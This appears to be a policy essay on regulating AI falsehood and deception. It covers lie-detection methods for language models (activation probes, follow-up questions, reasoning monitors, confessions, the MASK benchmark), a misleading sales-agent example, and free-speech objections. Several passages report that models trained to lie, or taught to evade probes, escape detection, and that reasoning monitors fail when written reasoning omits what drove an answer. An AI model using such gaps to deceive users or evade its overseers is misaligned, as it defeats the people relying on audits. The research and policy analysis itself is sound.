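The probe on "did you lie?" scored 0.85 when the researchers produced the same secrecy about gender through instructions rather than training, so the training itself seems to have made the lie harder to detect. All the detectors tended to work better on more capable models, but the researchers showed this only for lies told on instruction, across 31 models.

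Developers could also defeat a probe on purpose. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can learn to evade readings of its internal states, and recommends combining such readings with other checks in an audit. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for particular kinds of deception.

A regulator would need access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders, and probably a new probe for each model. Cooney and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does the same in its study of lie detection.

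### Whether probes find beliefs at all

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two earlier methods for reading beliefs from a model's activations and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. They also argue on conceptual grounds that, even if language models have beliefs, such methods are unlikely to find them.

A probe learns whatever separates the sentences that researchers labelled true from those they labelled false. That could be the model's own belief or whether most people would accept the sentence. The two usually coincide for simple facts, such as the capital of France, so a probe trained on simple facts may track either one. They differ for a popular misconception that the model believes to be false, which is where an investigator would most need the probe to be right.

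In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann reject several arguments that language models cannot have beliefs. A system may need to track the truth to achieve other goals, and whether language models do so is largely a question for experiments.

Probes have improved since 2023, but the results of Cooney and colleagues show that failure to generalise is still a serious problem. This would make deception hard to prove in court. A company accused of running a dishonest system could call an expert to say that the probe had detected unusual wording, or a topic that resembled the lies in its training set, rather than deception. The prosecution would have to rule out these explanations for the answer at issue, and no current method can do that reliably.

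### Follow-up questions and written reasoning

Some detection methods need only a model's answers. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and used its answers to classify the earlier statement as a lie or not. The investigator does not need to know the true answer. The method assumes that lying changes how a model answers later, unrelated questions.

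Cooney and colleagues report that a lie detector had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told to achieve a goal, meaning that a randomly chosen lie had a 76% chance of being rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Their own version of the detector, which used 50 yes-or-no questions, did no better than chance on models trained to lie. A model that has learned to tell one particular lie may show no general sign of dishonesty.

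Asking a model directly whether it lied works surprisingly well. Anthropic found that models asked to classify their own statements as truthful or not achieved an average AUROC of 0.82. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its MASK answers without the pressure to lie, its reports agreed with the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases. But this method assumes that a model that lied once will be honest when asked about it. Some models keep lying, and a model that made an honest mistake will sincerely deny having lied.

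Another language model can read a model's written reasoning for signs of a lie. This method scored 0.82 on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained, far better than any other method they tried. The comparison favours this method, because they verified the models' hidden beliefs by reading the same reasoning and discarded responses in which it showed no clear sign of the belief. The method fails when a model's written reasoning leaves out what determined its answer, and many companies do not let outsiders see the full reasoning.

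### Confessions

Developers can also train models to report their own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early proof of concept in which a model gives its ordinary answer, then a confession that reports any broken instructions or unintended shortcuts. Training rewards the confession only for honesty. Boaz Barak and three OpenAI colleagues, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. The model keeps any reward it gained by misbehaving, so it loses nothing by admitting what it did. Barak and his colleagues hypothesize that this will make confessions as honest as possible.

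The method assumes that a model can recognise its own misconduct, so it does not reveal honest mistakes. Trainers can reward honest confessions only where they can tell which ones are honest. Models also sometimes confess falsely. When Cooney and colleagues built their "did you lie?" probe, they had to filter out replies in which a model claimed to have lied after telling the truth.

Anthropic's best honesty training method raised models' average honesty from 27% to 52% on prompts that encouraged deception. Adding suitable instructions raised it to 65%, which still left about a third of responses dishonest.

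Even very accurate confessions would make poor evidence for penalties, because if a regulator fined companies for each confession, they would stop training their models to confess. A law could instead require companies to collect and investigate confessions, and penalise companies that ignored repeated reports of the same problem.

### What a certificate could establish

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. A system that lies to testers will lie in at least some circumstances, while one that doesn't may be honest or may have recognised the test. A certifier could therefore reasonably refuse a certificate because of a bad result, but it should treat a good result as provisional until it has examined conversations with real customers.

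xAI already uses MASK as a release test. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) requires a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% before deployment. Eight of the ten models that Ren and colleagues list would pass. The critical forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing a framework with this limit, although the model's rate was 71.9%. The company said that it intended the model for programming and did not expect wide use as a general assistant.

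That may be a sensible reason to treat a programming model differently. But users gain little from a limit that the provider sets, tests and can waive when a product fails. A legal certificate would need an outside tester, and lawmakers would have to settle the exceptions in advance.

### Judging the effect on a reasonable person

The law can avoid the question of what an AI system believes by considering how the system's statements affect people, as the FTC's reasonable-consumer test does. An authority applying this test needs the conversation, the relevant facts and evidence of how people would understand the conversation, but not the model's activations or a theory of machine belief.

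A consumer-protection test treats lies and honest mistakes alike, which suits a rule meant to protect customers, because they lose the same money either way. But a developer cannot use the test to decide whether to correct a system's information or its incentives. The test also does little about a model that hides its aims from its own developers, since no consumer is misled. Researchers who worry about that danger still need methods that reveal what information a model has.

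### A sales agent that gives only favourable facts

Suppose a shop's sales agent has the results of four rain tests on a coat. The coat passed the lightest test and failed the other three. A customer asks whether it will keep her dry on a walking holiday in Scotland. The agent replies that the coat passed a laboratory rain test, has taped seams and is popular with walkers. All of this is true. She buys the coat and is soaked on the first day.

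Lie detectors are poorly suited to this case because the agent has not stated anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false. For the question of what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Berger then trained probes on 6,217 true and false statements and checked which answers they flagged.

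| Answers flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9b |
|---|---|---|
| False | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Misleading but not false | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Honest | 22.7% | 17.5% |

The probes did considerably better when trained on questions and answers together instead of isolated statements. They flagged 74.2% of the misleading answers for Llama and 63.9% for Gemma, with fewer false alarms. The models were small and the misleading answers were prepared in advance, so the figures may not apply to a sales agent that composes its own replies. The results still show that a probe for false statements should not also be used as a test for deception.

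The other methods would probably do no better with the sales agent:

- MASK would look for a claim about whether the coat is waterproof in heavy rain. The reply makes no such claim, so it would count as an evasion and raise the agent's honesty score. The researchers acknowledge in a forum post on *The MASK Benchmark* that such omissions still manipulate what users believe.
- If the customer asks "Did you lie?", the agent can truthfully answer no. She would learn more by asking whether someone who had seen all the test results would call the reply misleading.
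- If the shop told the agent to mention only a product's good points, the agent followed its instructions and has no breach of them to confess.

Perjury law has a similar gap. In *Bronston v. United States*, which Berger discusses, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. He had also had personal accounts, but his answer was true and was not perjury.

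The case against the shop is much easier to make under the reasonable-consumer test. The customer asked about prolonged rain, the agent's reply implied that the coat was suitable for it, and the omitted results matter to the decision to buy. If the shop disputes that people would read the reply this way, the authority could test it by showing the reply to 200 shoppers and a version with all four test results to another 200. If 70% of the first group think the coat suits heavy rain, compared with 20% of the second, the omission has misled about half the shoppers in the first group.

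The customer doesn't learn about the failed tests whether the shop told the agent to omit them, the agent learned to omit them because it was rewarded for sales, or someone forgot to upload them. An authority could order the shop to make the agent mention those tests whenever a customer asks about rain, and then check compliance by asking the agent 500 such questions. The shop would not have to disclose the tests to a customer who asked only whether the coat came in blue.

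### Research, certification and penalties

Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that lie detectors will help auditors who also use other tools. But they say current methods are far from supporting confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that a model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal.

Punishing a company because its system lied would require something close to reliable detection of individual lies. If lies are rare, false alarms outnumber them, as they do when software checks facts. If 1 in 1,000 of a chatbot's answers is a lie, only about 7% of the flags from the probe that caught 73.2% of lies would be right. A flag would therefore be no basis for a fine, but the probe would still help an auditor, because reading the 1,070 or so answers it flags in every 100,000 is much less work than reading them all.

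The table gives a judgement of what each method can currently support.

| Method | Research | Certification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Yes, for comparing models | As one part of the test, with lies and evasions reported separately | No |
| Probes | Yes | Only to select answers for closer examination | No |
| Follow-up questions and written reasoning | Yes | Only to select answers for closer examination | As supporting evidence at most |
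| Confessions | Yes | A certifier could require a system for collecting them | No, except for ignoring them |
| Reasonable-consumer test | Yes, for measuring effects on people | Yes, if the conversations are realistic | Yes |

Lawmakers who still want heavier penalties for deliberate deception can base them on the intentions of people at the company, which courts already know how to establish. If the shop's managers told the agent to leave out failed tests, that instruction is evidence of intent. If they learned from complaints that the agent was doing so and let it continue because sales had risen, their messages may also show intent.

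## Free speech and the danger of official truth

Even if evaluators could identify every falsehood an AI system stated, a government might have no right to punish the company responsible. The First Amendment limits the US government's power to penalise speech, including much false speech. In any country, officials with the power to decide which AI statements are true could use it to censor, or make a current mistake harder to correct.

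### The constitutional objection

The objection to a general American law against false AI statements runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects AI output, because of the rights of the companies that build the systems or the people who use them.
2. The government cannot usually punish protected speech merely because it is false.
3. A general truthfulness rule would punish AI output merely because it is false.
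4. Such a rule is therefore probably unconstitutional.

The second premise rests mainly on the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez falsely claimed at a public meeting to have received the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. The Stolen Valor Act made such a lie a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The Court struck down the Act 6–3.

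Four of the six justices, led by Justice Anthony Kennedy, held that falsity alone does not remove a statement's protection. The government may restrict a few long-established categories of speech, including fraud, defamation and incitement, but the Supreme Court found no general exception for false statements among them. Kennedy objected that the Act covered a whispered conversation at home as well as a public speech, whether or not the liar hoped to gain anything. He argued that if Congress could ban lies about medals, it could ban lies about other subjects without any clear limit. He wrote that the country did not need "Oceania's Ministry of Truth", a reference to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

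Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan cast the other two votes against the Act on narrower grounds. They thought a more limited law might be constitutional, such as one that required proof of specific harm or covered only lies likely to cause it. The three dissenters would have upheld the Act because the lie was easy to verify and because a ban would deter no truthful speech, a point even Alvarez's lawyer conceded. Five of the nine justices were therefore open to some law against lying about medals. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower Act that banned telling such lies to obtain money or another benefit.

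The standard against negligent falsehoods looks more like the first Act than the second. It requires no proof of motive or harm, and the lack of those requirements in the first Act troubled the Court. It would also cover every subject. The dissenters' argument supports the standard only a little, because a company cannot be sure that all its system's answers are right in the way that people know whether they have won the Medal of Honor. Fear of penalties would therefore suppress some true answers.

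### Laws that fit the exceptions

A law that stays within fraud, defamation or false advertising is much safer under the First Amendment. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, expects defamation law to apply to AI output even if the First Amendment protects most of it. He thinks a chatbot's disclaimer should no more protect an AI company from a libel suit than a front-page warning about inaccuracies would protect a newspaper. He also argues that AI companies cannot rely on Section 230, which shields websites from liability for content other people provide, because an AI program composes its own sentences.

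Commercial advertising receives less protection than other speech. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) gives the Supreme Court's two reasons: sellers can easily check claims about their own products, and they have too much to gain from advertising for regulation to deter them. Both reasons apply to a shop's chatbot describing the shop's coats and refund policy, though neither applies well to a chatbot's answer about the French Revolution.

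American law already sets an accuracy standard for one kind of automated output. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile reports on people to use reasonable procedures to make those reports accurate. The FTC enforced it against RealPage, whose tenant-screening tool wrongly linked some applicants to criminal records, and announced a similar settlement with RentGrow in July 2026. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, notes that courts have repeatedly upheld the Act. The Act covers a defined kind of report that landlords and lenders use to make decisions, so it is a better precedent for a rule about medical or financial answers than for a rule about everything a chatbot says.

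### Whose speech a chatbot's answer might be

Scholars disagree about the first premise, that the First Amendment protects AI output. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) reports that some base protection on users' rights to receive information and to create their own speech, while others deny that the output is protected. The table lists the three possible holders of the right.

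| Whose right? | Argument for protection | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's, as speaker | It chooses training data and rewards some answers over others, much as a publisher sets a newspaper's policy | Nobody at the company wrote or foresaw most of the answers |
| The user's, as speaker | The system is a tool for producing speech, like a camera | Someone who asks a question is not expressing the answer |
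| The user's, as listener | People may receive information whoever produced it | Words do not become speech merely because somebody reads them |

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson consider the listener's right the strongest basis for protecting AI output. They rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court protected Americans' right to receive political propaganda from foreign governments without deciding whether the senders had any rights. Readers also have a protected interest in reading Aristotle, although he is dead. The three scholars admit it is hard to say whether a provider has speech rights in answers its staff could not predict, but they think users' rights may make it unnecessary to decide.

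*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) replies that when a chatbot answers, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Salib argues that developers build these systems to say almost anything, including opinions the developers would reject, so the answers are no more the developers' expression than a child's words are her parents'. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so it cannot claim a right in words that express none of their ideas. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds that having a listener does not turn a sound into speech, as when someone hears a tree fall.

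Salib accepts that users have rights as listeners but thinks these are weaker than speakers' rights. His main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Court let the government exclude a Belgian Marxist whom American academics wanted to hear, and required only a legitimate reason. But the government has unusual power over who enters the country, so the case may have little bearing on a chatbot someone uses at home. Salib also concedes that *Kleindienst* may be exceptional where the government targets a particular viewpoint.

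Salib expects rules against false AI output to survive legal challenges easily. Courts protect some human falsehoods to avoid deterring the valuable speech mixed in with them, and he argues that this concern disappears when the speaker has no rights. But deterring valuable speech also harms listeners. If a company that fears fines makes its medical chatbot refuse every question about a new treatment, patients miss the correct answers along with the wrong ones. Salib advises legislators to police factual accuracy and leave opinion alone, which would reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

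### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Courts have not settled the dispute. After her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had pushed him to do so. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, but on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument for the time being (The Star, *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots*, 2025).

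midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk* reports that the judge in Garcia's lawsuit wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Garcia's lawyers had cited an earlier case about Blackie, a talking cat. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts that the court in that case saw no need for Blackie's owners to assert his free speech rights, since he could speak for himself. Garcia argued that a company likewise cannot claim speech rights on behalf of something that is not a person.

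Judge Conway held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have*. The free speech organisation FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case settled, as Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* reported in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her decision.

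Other evidence is mixed. Volokh notes that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case, four Supreme Court justices suggested that decisions made by AI might deserve less protection than human ones. The ACLU cites federal rulings from California in 2025 and Hawaii in 2026 that protected political speech made with AI, but those cases involved people using AI to express their own messages.

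A legislature can probably enforce rules against fraudulent, defamatory and misleading commercial output whichever side is right. A rule against false answers on every subject would depend on courts accepting something like Salib's theory.

### The objections to the FTC's proposal

The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering led civil liberties groups to apply these arguments to accuracy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), which campaign on technology and free expression, compare the proposal with a rule for newspapers. In their example, an agency announces that newspapers have promised their readers the truth, then requires any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer. Few people would regard this as ordinary consumer protection. The groups accept that the FTC can pursue specific false statements that cause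 commercial injury, but not that it can enforce a general interest in accuracy. They warn that a future Commission could use the same power over answers about climate science, vaccine safety or American history.

The comparison relies on *Moody*, in which the Court treated platforms' choices about which posts to display as expression. The ACLU sees similar choices in OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT, which direct the model to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. It distinguishes these choices from conduct, such as using a tool to reject a job applicant. That is a decision about the applicant, so a state can prohibit discrimination in it without regulating speech.

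The newspaper comparison is persuasive when a chatbot describes an election, but much less so when it describes a shop's returns policy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also argue that accuracy is a clear concept for a diagnostic tool with labelled data, but incoherent for a language model's behaviour as a whole. They are right that no single figure can describe everything a model says, but evaluators can still measure how often it gets a defined set of questions wrong, and a law could refer to that set.

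Requiring disclosure instead does not remove the constitutional problem. The government may require companies to publish purely factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. The three groups say that the FTC would go beyond this by making a company declare that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, which the company might sincerely deny. They would prefer that the company publish existing facts and documents, such as its training sources and system prompt. They consider benchmarks too unreliable for the government to require companies to publish the results, though a company could use them to support claims it chose to advertise.

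The groups also call the proposal a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone has shown the speech to be unlawful. Courts presume that such restrictions are unconstitutional. The argument would be stronger against compulsory certification, under which a company could not release a system until officials had approved its answers. Adjudication is easier to defend because the penalty comes only after a particular statement has been proved false. The groups accept that the government may set conditions for the models it buys, so the truth-seeking clause in federal contracts is less vulnerable.

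### The political objection

A standard can be constitutional and still be dangerous, and other countries have different protections for speech. The political objection applies everywhere:

1. To enforce a general truthfulness standard, somebody has to decide which statements are false.
2. Those evaluators will make mistakes, and governments and pressure groups will try to control them.
3. AI systems will repeat the evaluators' conclusions to millions of people, who will have less reason to question them.
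4. The standard may therefore spread and preserve some falsehoods more effectively than unregulated AI would.

Evans and colleagues warn of capture, in which politicians might appoint sympathetic evaluators who classify their critics' claims as false. Accepted views might also harden without anyone intending it, which they call ossification. Capture can lead to ossification if later evaluators treat earlier decisions as precedent, or use AI evaluators that learned from them. A political judgement could then outlast the government that made it. Evans and colleagues also worry that controls on AI might spread to people, who might have to get an AI assistant to vouch for what they say. China's use of "mainstream perception" as a benchmark for accuracy shows how easily an official test of accuracy can come to measure whether a claim is acceptable rather than whether it is true.

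Their answer is partly that some rules on AI falsehood will probably appear anyway, so careful planning makes bad ones less likely. In an online discussion of the proposal, one reader doubted that planning would help. The reader argued that people would learn to ignore AI systems that talked obvious nonsense, but that an official certificate would persuade people to believe the party line. Evans and a co-author replied that companies will make their systems fairly reliable on uncontroversial subjects, because systems that constantly state wild falsehoods are not very useful, and that people would then trust them on other subjects too. The co-author also thought it usually better to fix a problem than to leave it alone for fear of complacency.

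Another exchange concerned how far political bias would spread. One participant expected all but extremely biased evaluators to judge many questions fairly, because questions such as whether a doctor has experience with a particular illness have little to do with politics. A sceptic answered that even a milder bias might teach a system to serve the evaluators' politics and distort its answers on apparently unrelated subjects. This is conjecture, but evaluators could test it by checking whether systems trained on biased judgements also do worse on neutral questions.

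### Testing the safeguards on stomach ulcers

In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two researchers in Perth, Australia, found a bacterium in most of their ulcer patients and argued that it was a cause. Many specialists dismissed the idea, partly because they doubted that bacteria could live in stomach acid. In 1994 a US National Institutes of Health expert panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize. Suppose chatbots and a truthfulness standard had existed in 1985, and a patient had asked a chatbot what caused her ulcer.

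Limiting the standard to egregious falsehoods might not have protected the correct answer. If the chatbot had replied "A bacterium probably caused it", confident specialists could have called this an obvious error. The limit protects claims that experts openly dispute, but not correct claims that nearly all of them mistakenly reject. Legislators could improve the limit by defining an egregious falsehood as one that contradicts a record anyone can check, such as a drug's label.

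Allowing dissent with a caveat would have helped more. The chatbot could have said that most doctors blamed acid and stress, but that two researchers had found a bacterium in most of their ulcer patients. Given the evidence available in 1985, this would have been better than stating either view as fact. Evans and colleagues would even let a system make a claim that evaluators would probably consider false, if it said so first. They regard it as a warning sign that a standard has gone wrong if it bans an opinion even when stated with caveats.

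However, the caveats would have been one-sided. A chatbot could have said "Stress and acid cause ulcers" without qualification, because the evaluators believed it. To be even-handed, the evaluators would have had to penalise overconfidence in accepted views too, but people seldom notice overconfidence in views they share.

Evaluators who can revise their decisions can eventually correct an error. The standard covers only AI systems, so it would not have stopped Marshall and Warren from publishing. Evans and colleagues also want decisions to rest on outside evidence rather than precedent, so a company penalised in 1985 could have asked for a new ruling after each new trial of antibiotics. But evaluators who waited for a consensus might not have changed their ruling until 1994. Cancelling the fine then would have compensated the company without helping patients who had spent nine years on drugs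 that only reduced acid. A fixed date for review, and a right for any researcher to request an earlier one, would shorten the delay. Evaluators would also have to retrain any software trained on the old ruling.

Users could instead choose among competing evaluators. One reader in the online discussion imagined evaluators for the whole range of human beliefs, so that a certificate would show which beliefs a system followed. The patient could have picked an evaluator who took the bacterial theory seriously, but she could just as easily have picked one who approved of a worthless herbal cure, and she had no reliable way to know which to trust. Another reader feared that the public would divide, with each major ideology having its own AI tools and censorship. People who did not fully agree with any of these ideologies would have to put up with some propaganda.

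The reply was that standards could be voluntary and need not come from governments. A choice of evaluators suits voluntary certificates better than legal penalties, because a company facing a fine would choose the most lenient evaluator. Evaluators could also publish how often later evidence had overturned their decisions, which would give users a better basis than ideology for choosing among them.

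Having several evaluators makes it harder for one group to control them all, but Evans and colleagues admit that somebody is then more likely to capture at least one. They suggest decentralised bodies modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets. A critic pointed to complaints of political bias in Wikipedia, and noted that prediction markets work only where events soon settle the question. In 1985, a market on the result of a planned antibiotic trial could have worked, but one on why one group earns less than another could not, because no single event would settle it.

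A duty confined to medicine would still have applied to the ulcer claim. Legislators could confine it further, to matters such as doses, drug interactions and approved uses. A provider in 1985 would then have been liable if its chatbot misstated the dose of an antibiotic, but not for what the chatbot said about the causes of ulcers.

Narrow scope is also the best of these protections against deliberate capture. A government that controls the evaluators can call mild criticism egregious, ignore caveats and refuse to reopen cases. But if the law gives the evaluators power only over claims about drug doses, they cannot use it to suppress claims about an election. Caveats and prompt review protect better against honest mistakes, and neither is burdensome.

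### Whether a rule against deception needs a judge of truth

Even a rule against deception requires somebody to decide what is false, because people are misled only if they come to believe something false. An authority that applied the reasonable-consumer test in 1985 to a chatbot recommending antibiotics for ulcers would probably have consulted the same specialists who were mistaken about the treatment. The FTC's rule that advertisers need a reasonable basis for their claims makes the decision easier, since the agency can assess the seller's evidence without settling the scientific question, but the agency still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

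A rule requiring honesty comes closer to avoiding official truth. An investigator would compare the chatbot's answer with what the chatbot believes, so a chatbot that found Marshall and Warren convincing could say so. But current methods cannot establish a chatbot's beliefs reliably enough to justify penalties, and the rule would also permit any false statement the chatbot believed.

The authority has to judge the fewest facts about the world when a company deceives people about itself. Suppose that in 1985 a maker of acid-reducing drugs had advertised an ulcer chatbot as independent but secretly trained it to dismiss the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The authority could prove the deception from the company's advertising and training instructions, without deciding what causes ulcers.
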